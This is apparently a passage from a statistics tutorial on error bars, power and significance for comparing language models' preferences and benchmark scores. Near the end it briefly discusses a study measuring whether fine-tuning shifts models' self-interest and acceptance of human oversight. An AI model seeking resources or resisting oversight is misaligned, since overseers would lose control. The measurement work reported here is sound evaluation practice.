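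The rankings don't necessarily represent competing values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 cities, two of its rankings put Denver third and the dominant one put it 41st, which looks like confusion about a fact. The two largest components in human answers to the car dilemmas are easier to interpret, because one favors children and pregnant women and the other favors doctors and executives.

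A mixture also doesn't explain all the cycles. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas but still had more violations than chance would produce. So did OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where its excess was among the largest in the study. Cycles could also arise if a model compares different features in different pairs, such as age in one and profession in another. The paper acknowledges that its method can't separate several rankings from noise correlated across items. The evidence against one ranking with independent noise is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of rankings.

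If a model switches between rankings, the effect on reproducibility depends on how long it keeps each one. Suppose it follows two rankings equally often and picks the horse over the kayak 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. If it chooses a ranking at random for each answer, 20 answers are statistically the same as 20 flips of a fair coin, so the choice rate has a standard error of 0.11 and the answers to this pair alone can't reveal the mixture.

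If something keeps the model on one ranking for a whole run, about half the runs will give a choice rate near 0.9 and the other half near 0.1. The standard deviation between runs is then about 0.4, and collecting more answers in each run barely reduces it. The average over many runs would be reproducible at 0.5, although no single run would have a rate near that. The model could stay on one ranking if a researcher asks all the questions in one conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones. A fixed context or system prompt could also favour one ranking, which might explain some of the effects that Trhlik et al. and Won et al. found, although neither study tests this.

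Some of the variation between runs may therefore come from a change in the mix of stable rankings. Researchers can check this by testing whether answers to different pairs shift together. If the runs that favour the horse over the kayak also tend to favour the same options in several unrelated pairs, independent noise is unlikely to explain the variation, and reporting the separate patterns would be more informative than averaging them.

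## Which sources of variance a comparison between models must include

Suppose a researcher pairs 200 critically acclaimed films with 200 commercial hits and asks two models to choose one film from each pair. One model picks the acclaimed film in 60% of its answers, and the other in 55.5%. To judge whether the 4.5-point gap is more than chance, the researcher needs its standard error, which depends on what the researcher wants to claim. For this experiment, the standard error could be from 1.2 to 3.0 points, and higher still for a claim about a training method.

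### The error of a difference

The gap would change if the researcher used other pairs of films, collected new answers, or changed the configuration, which here means anything that all the pairs share, such as the wording of the question, the provider and the day. With $n$ pairs, $K$ answers per pair from each model and $C$ configurations, the variance of the gap is

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pairs}}}{n} + \frac{v_A + v_B}{nK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{config}}}{C}$$

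The true difference between the models varies from one pair of films to another, and $\sigma_{\text{pairs}}$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Model A might choose the acclaimed film 40 percentage points more often than model B in one pair and 20 points less often in another. Only using more pairs can reduce this part of the error.

The middle term is the binomial noise in the answers, where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two models' average values of $p(1-p)$. It shrinks with more pairs or more answers per pair.

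Finally, $\sigma_{\text{config}}$ is the standard deviation of the gap across configurations. A wording contributes to it only if it shifts the two models' choice rates by different amounts, for example by adding five points to one and none to the other. Only more configurations can reduce this term.

Say that $\sigma_{\text{pairs}}$ is 0.30, each model gives ten answers per pair, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are both 0.15, and $\sigma_{\text{config}}$ is 0.03 over three wordings. Then

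$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{0.09}{200} + \frac{0.30}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.0009}{3} = 0.00045 + 0.00015 + 0.00030 = 0.00090$$

and the standard error is 0.030. Unlimited answers to the same pairs would remove only the 0.00015, leaving a standard error of 0.027. The researcher could do better by spreading the same 2,000 answers per model more widely:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 pairs, ten answers each, three wordings | 0.030 |
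| The same with unlimited answers | 0.027 |
| 200 pairs, ten answers each, 50 wordings | 0.025 |
| 1,000 pairs, two answers each, three wordings | 0.023 |
| 1,000 pairs, two answers each, 50 wordings | 0.016 |

The formula leaves out the possibility that a wording changes the gap for some pairs and not for others. With hundreds of pairs, this usually adds little variance.

The researcher doesn't need to separate the noise between pairs from the noise in the answers. The observed differences for the 200 pairs contain both, so dividing their standard deviation, here about 0.35, by $\sqrt{200}$ gives a combined standard error of 0.024. The configuration term is harder to estimate because it requires several configurations, and three give only a rough estimate. If three wordings give a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.016 to 0.19.

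### How the claim decides which terms count

A researcher may leave out a source of variance if the claim doesn't extend beyond the cases tested. The same data therefore support some claims better than others:

| Claim about the two models | Terms that count | Standard error | A gap of 4.5 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They differ on these pairs, in these wordings | Answers | 0.012 | 3.7 |
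| They differ on these pairs, however one asks | Answers, configurations | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| They differ on pairs like these, in these wordings | Answers, pairs | 0.024 | 1.8 |
| They differ on pairs like these, however one asks | All three | 0.030 | 1.5 |

Sometimes a claim should cover only the exact items tested. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where all that matters is how well someone answers those questions. A ranking of named politicians is similar, because anyone who repeats it will use the same names. But "this model likes acclaimed films more than that one does" is a claim about films in general, and another researcher would test it with other films.

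Variance between items matters even when the models' answers are not random. Wang imagines two models that each give the same answer every time they see a given question. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. Another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, since each score has a standard deviation of five questions.

Counting the variance between pairs makes a general claim possible, but a hand-picked list may still be unrepresentative. If the researcher chose the acclaimed films from a single decade, the standard error would apply at best to a claim about other films from that decade.

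### Wording effects that more data cannot remove

Most published error bars leave out the configuration term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines studies in which language models label or grade text, and splits the variance among items, wordings, judges (the models that do the grading) and their interactions. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites the same work for a range of 40% to 60%, which may come from an earlier version.

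Intervals that leave out the variance from wording and judge become less reliable as the data set grows. Messing had language models judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, using five wordings and three judges, and took the average over all 15 combinations as the target. With a single wording and judge, the usual 95% intervals covered the target reasonably well at 100 matches, but only 78% of the time at 2,000. More data narrow the interval but don't remove the shift caused by the choice of wording and judge, and the same is true of a shift caused by a change in the mix of providers.

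Messing's percentages do not carry over to forced-choice experiments, because the largest source of variance in the safety data was the choice of judge, and a forced choice between two letters needs no judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that also needs no judge, all wording-related sources together accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. That figure excludes a fifth prompt wording, which lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on and were cut off. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

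The size of the wording term therefore depends on which wordings the researcher includes. They should all ask the same question and request the answer in the same form. Asking which of two numbers a model would "put first" instead of which it prefers would inflate the term, because that changes what the experiment measures. Messing recommends a small pilot study that crosses the wordings, judges and settings likely to vary, to find where the variance lies before paying for the full experiment.

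Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks, shows that leaving out sources of variance can make a ranking look more certain than it is. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Messing also included the variance between tasks and between harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools. The effect of changing the harness varied between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With these sources included, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs.

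### Comparing models on the same pairs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts methods from experimental science to language-model tests. One recommendation is paired comparison, which means giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' true scores on a question, then

$$\text{Var}(x_A - x_B) = \text{Var}(x_A) + \text{Var}(x_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)$$

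The covariance is positive when the models tend to score high on the same questions, and subtracting it lowers the error at no cost. For two equally variable models with a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance between questions. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

The film example already includes this reduction in variance. With average choice rates of 60% and 55.5% and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.15, the variance of each model's choice rates across pairs must be a little over 0.09. If the two models had judged different films, these variances would add up to about 0.19 instead of the 0.09 in the example, and the standard error would be 0.037 instead of 0.030.

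Adaptive designs lose most of this advantage because they choose different pairs for each model. Researchers comparing models can fix a common set of pairs in advance, give it to every model, and use the adaptively chosen pairs only to improve the fitted utilities.

Wang measured how much pairing and repeated answers help, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, these are the typical smallest differences that reach significance at the 0.05 level when the models get about half the questions right:

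| Analysis | One answer per question | Many answers, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's score on its own | 11 points | 8 points |
| Differences question by question | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because two models with similar overall scores tend to do well on the same questions. Once the analysis is paired, the noise from the answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the noise from the answers. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers.

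The film example would look much the same with one answer per pair, with a standard deviation of 0.55 from the answers and 0.30 from the pairs. With ten answers per pair, the answers add less noise than the pairs, so further answers help little.

Preference experiments may benefit less from pairing than Wang's tests do. The same problems are hard for models of similar ability, but two models with the same average preference for acclaimed films could still differ on most individual films. Wang notes that all the data come from tests of correctness, so the researcher has to measure $\sigma_{\text{pairs}}$ in a preference experiment.

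Wang also shows how to measure answer noise accurately from a few runs. If a model answers 100 questions by coin flip in each of five runs, a variance estimate based on the spread of the five total scores is typically about 70% too high or too low. Calculating the variance of the five answers to each question and averaging over the questions reduces the typical error to about 3%.

The second method assumes that answers to different questions vary independently. A change of provider between runs would shift many answers together, and averaging question by question would miss this. If the total scores vary much more than the question-level estimate predicts, the runs probably differ in something besides the random draws.

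### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise exaggerates weak preferences. Miller advises against this in the section "Don't touch the thermostat!", unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature.

Suppose a model's choice rates across pairs at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rates have a variance of 1/12 and the answer noise averages 1/6, so a single answer per pair has a total variance of 1/4. Temperature zero turns every rate below 0.5 into 0 and every rate above it into 1. This removes the answer noise but triples the variance between pairs to 1/4, so the total stays the same. The researcher is worse off, because collecting more answers per pair would reduce the total towards 1/12 at temperature 1 but has no effect on it at temperature zero.

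Wang's measurements fit this account. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the noise came from variation in the sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

A tiny spread between runs at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that a comparison is precise. Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026), in *VANTAGE-Bench*, make this point about their own results. Their benchmark tests how well models understand images and video, mostly from fixed cameras of the kind found in warehouses and on roads. They ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with three seeds at temperature zero, and also calculated 95% intervals by resampling the test items:

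| Task | Standard deviation across seeds | 95% interval from resampling items |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about videos | 0.09 | ±2.68 |
| Verifying events | 0.31 | ±7.64 |
| Describing events in a video | 0.32 | ±2.26 |
| Tracking an object | 0.40 | ±2.90 |
| Pointing to a place in an image | 0.42 | ±2.94 |

On questions about videos, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.44 and Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 67.95. If both models' scores vary between seeds by 0.09, the gap of 1.5 points is about 12 standard errors. If the standard error is instead calculated from variation across questions, the gap is about 0.8 standard errors. Pairing the two models' results by question would probably reduce that standard error a little. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score, which would make the gap 1.1 standard errors.

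Bhat and colleagues conclude that the spread across seeds shows that a score is reproducible but cannot be used to judge whether two models differ. They add that even their wider intervals leave out the effects of changing the prompt or decoding settings. In a preference experiment, five nearly identical runs at temperature zero on the same pairs likewise show that the software is stable, but not whether the result would hold for another 200 films.

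### Claims about a training method

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are two particular models, and a researcher who compares them doesn't need to ask what would have happened if their developers had trained them again. A claim that one training method produces a stronger taste for acclaimed films than another is different, because a second run of the same method produces a different model. If the choice rate varies between training runs with standard deviations $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, and the researcher trains $S$ models with each method, the variance of the gap grows by

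$$\frac{\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2}{S}$$

With both standard deviations at 0.03 and one run per method, the standard error in the film example rises from 0.030 to 0.052. Adding more films, answers or wordings could not bring it below 0.042. Five runs per method would reduce it to 0.035.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (August 2026) found that this kind of training variation was larger than the error researchers usually report. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and trained one version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the training seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test with greedy decoding. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured from single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

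Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. By sampling error they mean the effect of which 1,000 items the test happened to contain, not randomness in the answers. They are comparing spreads, not variances. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points. The standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 points, would then be about two and a half times as large, and the variance more than six times as large.

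Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for it. Most of the spread comes from one run, in which the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time. But the models reasoned in the same language under all three seeds. A training seed can evidently affect one measure a great deal and another hardly at all, so stable accuracy wouldn't guarantee stable preferences, or the reverse.

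Earlier work seems to contradict this. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their initial weights, and found that the variation between seeds was generally well below the 95% interval from the test items. But they compared a standard deviation with the half-width of an interval, which is about twice the standard error. On MMLU, the two figures are 0.57 and 0.72 points, so the standard error from the items is only 0.37. The standard deviation between seeds was larger than the standard error from the items on five of the 14 tests. All ten models also saw the data in the same order, which removed a source of variation present in the Greek study.

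Enough training runs can still establish a small effect. In the Greek study, one difference between recipes was 6.9 points, smaller than the range between seeds, but it could be established because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

Nutter and colleagues compared two training methods by the average strength of the resulting models' preferences. They calculated this from the fitted utilities, on a scale from 0 for a model that always splits its choices evenly to 100 for one that is always unanimous. On Qwen3-14B, the usual method averaged 33.4 and the new method 44.5, each across four models trained to have different hidden behaviours. The significance test used the four differences between the methods as its data, so it reflected some of the variation between training runs. On the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new method scored 63.4 and the usual method 56.8, but with only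 one training seed. Asking those two models more questions could show that they differ, but not that the training method caused the difference.

### Questions that belong together

The formula also assumes that the $n$ pairs are independent. Tests often break this assumption by asking several questions about one text, and Miller recommends clustered standard errors for them. With $d_i$ as the deviation of question $i$ from the average score, the clustered variance of the average is

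$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\ \sum_{i \neq j} d_i d_j$$

where the inner sum runs over all pairs of different questions within one cluster. If questions in a cluster tend to go right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the error rose by a factor of 1.9, which implies a correlation of only about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

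In preference experiments, all the answers about one pair form a cluster, including repeats, both orders and all translations. To study whether fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and treats the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this kind of analysis that resamples whole clusters instead of single answers.

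Giving each question its own paraphrases also lets incidental effects of wording average out over the questions. If every pair shares the same sentence, such as "Which film do you prefer?", any effect of that sentence applies to the whole experiment and belongs in the configuration term.

Pairs that share items are more difficult, since each pair belongs to two clusters at once. Suppose the researcher had only 20 acclaimed and 20 commercial films, and made 200 pairs from them with each film in ten pairs. Of the variance of 0.09 between pairs, let 0.03 come from the acclaimed film, 0.03 from the commercial film and 0.03 from the particular combination. The first term of the formula becomes

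$$\frac{0.03}{20} + \frac{0.03}{20} + \frac{0.03}{200} = 0.00315$$

This is seven times the value for 200 pairs of separate films, and it doubles the standard error of the gap from 0.030 to 0.060. Resampling the 200 pairs as if they were independent would miss the increase.

### Resampling items and refitting the utilities

A bootstrap suited to such data resamples the items instead of the pairs:

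1. Draw 20 acclaimed and 20 commercial films at random from the original lists, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every comparison between two drawn films. If one film came up twice and the other three times, count their comparison six times.
3. Refit the utilities of both models to this same draw, and recalculate the difference of interest.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

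Using the same draw for both models preserves the benefit of pairing. Refitting matters because a film's utility depends on the films it was compared with. Fitting the utilities once and then resampling the fitted values would treat every utility as exact. Average utilities of whole categories and exchange rates between lives require refitting, but a simple average of choice rates does not.

The method requires a reasonably dense set of comparisons. A draw contains about 63% of the items on average, and so about 40% of the pairs. In the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, with 8,965 pairs among 500 outcomes, that would leave roughly 3,600 pairs among 316 outcomes, which is plenty. With two pairs per outcome, the comparisons would split into unconnected groups whose utilities couldn't be put on a common scale. Since the scale of the utilities is a convention, the researcher also has to fix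 it the same way in every refit or compare quantities that don't depend on it, such as predicted choice rates.

The procedure weights each comparison by the product of two random counts. This counts noise specific to single pairs about three times, so the standard error is somewhat too large. Like any bootstrap, the procedure also leaves out variance from anything the experiment didn't vary. The researcher has to use separate runs to estimate the variance from wordings, providers and training runs, then add it to the bootstrap variance.

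## How small the variance must be before a difference counts

When a researcher completes several runs of each of two models, the spread between runs of the same model shows how large a gap between the models chance alone could produce. The runs must vary everything the claim covers, such as the items, the wording and the provider. Re-splitting one set of answers doesn't create new runs.

### The threshold

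Suppose we run each of two models $S$ times independently, and each model's result, such as a choice rate, has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs. Each model's average has a variance of $s^2/S$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/S}$.

If the researcher knew $s$ exactly, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors would be significant at the 5% level. But the researcher has to estimate $s$ from the same few runs, and the estimate is sometimes far too small by luck. Student's $t$ distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, which depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about $s$. Each model contributes $S-1$, for a total of $2S-2$. The gap counts as a difference if

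$$|\text{gap}| > t \, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{2}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two models' runs.

| Runs per model | $t$ | Gap needed | Largest $s$ at which a 5-point gap counts | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | $4.3s$ | 1.2 points | $5.7s$ |
| 3 | 2.78 | $2.3s$ | 2.2 points | $3.1s$ |
| 5 | 2.31 | $1.5s$ | 3.4 points | $2.0s$ |
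| 10 | 2.10 | $0.94s$ | 5.3 points | $1.3s$ |
| 20 | 2.02 | $0.64s$ | 7.8 points | $0.9s$ |

The third run helps most, since it nearly halves the gap needed for significance. A researcher who used 1.96 instead of the critical value of $t$ would find a significant difference between two identical models 12% of the time with three runs each, and 19% of the time with two.

A single run per model gives no estimate of $s$, so the estimate has to come from elsewhere. If that estimate is reliable, the gap between two models must exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $2.8s$, to count. When Won and colleagues repeated their dilemmas in English, Claude Opus 4.8 had an extremity of 0.82 and Claude Haiku 0.98. This 0.16 gap counts if $s$ is below 0.058. Randomness in the answers would give an $s$ of at most about 0.04, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But changing the client had moved Opus's score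 by 0.32 in the Korean version, so the English result can't be assumed to hold with other clients.

### Passing the test and having a good chance to pass it

A true gap exactly as large as the threshold will fail the test about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With five runs per model and an $s$ of 3 points, a measured gap of 4.4 points is significant, but the true gap must be about 6 points for the test to have 80% power.

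With low power, significant results also tend to exaggerate the difference. If the true gap in this example were 3 points, the test would detect it only about 29% of the time, mostly when chance had made the measured gap larger.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a common approximation to work out how many training runs their study of Greek reasoning needed. For a true gap $\Delta$ and 90% power, the number per method is

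$$S \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With their estimate of 4.4 points for $s$, detecting a gap of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method and detecting a gap of 3.2 points takes 40, both more than they could run.

The same reasoning applies when the standard error comes from variation between questions instead of runs. For 80% power, the true gap must be at least about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). In an example by Miller, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions even with no randomness in the answers. In another, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The film comparison, with a standard error of 3.0 points, had 80% power only for gaps of at least 8.4 points. If the true gap were 4.5 points, the experiment would detect it about a third of the time.

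### When the models share their runs

If both models face the same items, wording and data split in each run, the researcher can subtract one result from the other run by run. With $s_d$ as the standard deviation of these differences, the threshold becomes

$$|\text{gap}| > t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{S}}$$

with only $S-1$ degrees of freedom. The gap must exceed $2.5s_d$ with three runs, $1.24s_d$ with five and $0.72s_d$ with ten.

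Pairing makes $s_d$ small when the two models' results rise and fall together, but it halves the degrees of freedom. When the two models are equally variable, pairing lowers the threshold only if the correlation between their results exceeds about 0.58 with three runs, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten. A researcher should choose the paired or unpaired test before seeing the results, since picking whichever passes would raise the false-positive rate.

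*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of how models reason about preferences, gives scores for three shared sets of generated tasks. GPT-6-Astra scored 92.85%, 93.19% and 91.67%, and Claude-5-Sonnet scored 87.50%, 86.18% and 88.06%. The average gap of 5.3 points exceeds the threshold whether or not the scores are paired by set, but the threshold is 2.0 points without pairing and 4.2 with it. Astra happened to do worst on the set where Claude did best, so subtracting the scores set by set increased the spread.

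The paper also points out that Astra, Claude and a third model finished in the same order on every set. If three models were equally good, this would happen one time in 36. With only two, it would happen one time in four, so being ahead on all three seeds is weak evidence that one of two models is better.

### How little three runs reveal about the spread

The estimate of $s$ is itself very uncertain. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for one model's true standard deviation is:

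| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 times the estimate | 6.3 times |
| 5 | 0.60 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.69 times | 1.8 times |
| 20 | 0.76 times | 1.5 times |

The multiplier $t$ already allows for the uncertainty in $s$ when a researcher tests a gap, but calculations of how many runs are needed usually don't. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated 11 runs for a 6.3-point gap, using an $s$ estimated from three runs. Putting the limits of their interval for $s$, 2.3 and 27.7 points, into the same formula gives three runs and about 400.

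*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds for such planning, which is much better but still rough. The number of runs needed grows with the square of $s$, so if a ten-run pilot leads to a plan for 20 runs, the number actually needed could be anywhere from 9 to 67.

Rules such as "use three seeds" are therefore incomplete without a minimum size for the gap. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a fluid-dynamics paper, trains each model with three seeds and calls a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation, $s$. With three runs per model, this rule has a false-positive rate of about 7%, close to the 5% that a threshold of $2.3s$ would give. The rate would be 18% with two runs and 1.3% with five. The paper also notes, correctly, that three seeds can rule out a large effect but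 not a small one, since a true gap must be about $3s$ to have an 80% chance of detection.

Another simple rule requires every run of one model to beat every run of the other. Two identical models would meet this condition 10% of the time with three runs each and 0.8% of the time with five. The rule doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, but it is too lax for three runs.

A researcher who can't run each model more times can pool the run-to-run spread from several models. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) pools repeated runs for five tokenizers this way. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) pools 15 pairs of training runs with five runs of one more configuration, which gives 19 degrees of freedom. If ten models each had three runs, the pooled estimate would have 20 degrees of freedom, and the threshold for a single planned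 comparison would fall from $2.3s$ to $1.7s$. Pooling assumes all the models are about equally variable, and two or three runs per model are too few to establish that. If one model is much noisier than the rest, the pooled threshold will be too low for it.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that earlier results can also help with planning tests whose questions come in related groups. On a mathematics test that creates many variants of each problem template, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten came from each of ten templates. A pilot on 15 other questions predicted this increase almost exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at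 least two code repositories.

Other models' published answers could serve as pilot data for a planned preference experiment. A collection of films from only ten directors might need such outside data, because ten directors give little information about how much preferences vary between directors. Qiu found the same problem with tasks from only two repositories, where 95% intervals based on resampling those repositories contained the target score just 53% of the time.

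### Small samples of answers

The threshold also assumes that the averages roughly follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem guarantees this for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many language-model tests are too small to rely on it. The paper simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

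The usual standard-error formula fails most obviously when all the answers agree. If a model picks the horse over the kayak 20 times out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% here, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every choice rate as equally likely, which is almost the same. In their simulations of questions that come in groups, even clustered standard errors were too small, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals.

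Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formulas work well with thousands of independent questions. But a preference experiment with 8,000 answers from three runs has a sample of only three for anything that shifts a whole run, such as the wording or the provider. Bootstrapping the three results doesn't help, because it only resamples the same three numbers. The resulting standard error is on average about a fifth too small, and an interval built from it also lacks the $t$ correction for small samples.

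### A ranking lost in noise

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models with 20 sampling seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the most variation on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have only 30 and 40 problems. With ten runs per model, two models' average scores must differ by 4.7 points for the difference to count if the standard deviation is 5 points, and by 14 if it is 15. The standard deviations in the paper's main results table, which uses ten seeds for these small tests, are mostly between 2 and 7 points, so the higher figures may be the range between the best and worst seeds.

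Several of the models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. The developers of one group, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of the three Open-RS models. Applying the threshold for ten runs to their published averages and standard deviations gives the following results for five of the versions:

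| Model | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain needed | Gain on AIME'25 | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

If Open-RS2 and the original model were each run once on AIME'24, the original would score higher about 39% of the time. Even ten runs are too few to rank the top models, DeepScaleR and FastCuRL. They were 0.7 points apart on AIME'24, and a gap of 5.2 points was needed to tell them apart.

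This $s$ leaves out variation from the choice of problems and from hardware. STILL-3 passes on AIME'24, but most of its gain disappears on the next year's problems. The seeds changed only the sampled answers, so the AIME'24 result applies to those 30 problems and not to competition mathematics in general. Moving one of the models to a different computing cluster changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.

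Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. Ten is a sensible minimum for these models, but no number of runs marks a sharp cutoff for reliable results, because the error shrinks gradually, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

### Comparing a model with itself

A null test checks the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. The researcher collects two sets of results from one model, labels them as two different models, and runs the full analysis. The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero about one time in twenty. If it excludes zero more often, the standard errors are too small or the procedure has a bug.

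Kaplan included this test in the study of whether fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, which test whether a model turns down extra resources or influence, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The interval for the difference excluded zero for two of the 40 configurations on these questions, for one on questions about accepting human oversight, and for none on harmful requests. Three false alarms in 120 tests are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 7%, so the intervals are probably not much too narrow.

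A null test can detect a problem only if that problem can affect its two halves differently. In Kaplan's study, readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points across server instances, and a null test that took both samples from the same server would miss this variation. If the real comparison uses two providers, or adaptive selection that gives each model different pairs, the null test should do the same.

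A comparison that should show no difference can also test a particular piece of software. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how much quality models lose when developers make them cheaper to run. One condition used a faster way of generating text that, in theory, leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, so any measured difference would point to a fault in the code. During development, this check exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like a loss of quality. A researcher comparing two models' preferences could similarly run one open model through the code written for each of the two.

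The null test also shows how small a shift the method can detect. With 30 questions and 80% power, Kaplan's smallest detectable shift in self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning. That model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, which left little room for variation. Without reasoning, or for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point shift would have taken 50 to 140 questions. For the test of harmful requests, which had only 35 single questions, it was 11 to 23 points.

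### Showing that two models do not differ

Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that they are the same, because a noisy experiment can miss a real difference. To support a claim of no difference, the researcher needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest gap too small to matter. The models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

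With five runs per model and an $s$ of 3.4 points, a measured gap above 5 points counts as a difference. The measured gap must be below about 1 point to show that the models are within 5 points of each other. A gap between 1 and 5 points establishes neither conclusion, which is common with so few runs.

In the fine-tuning study, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound for each result that showed no difference, which is the smallest margin around zero that would contain the 90% interval. For example, Qwen's self-interest score was 1.2 points lower after training on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice alone. The interval for this difference ran from −2.9 to 0.9, so the bound was 2.9 points. For Llama, the bound on the effect of training on correct advice was 8.6 points, too large to rule out a meaningful change.

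The bound of 2.9 points doesn't include variation between servers, and it applies only to the model with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same trained model scored 30 points lower than its counterpart trained on correct advice, so equivalence in one configuration doesn't establish equivalence in another.

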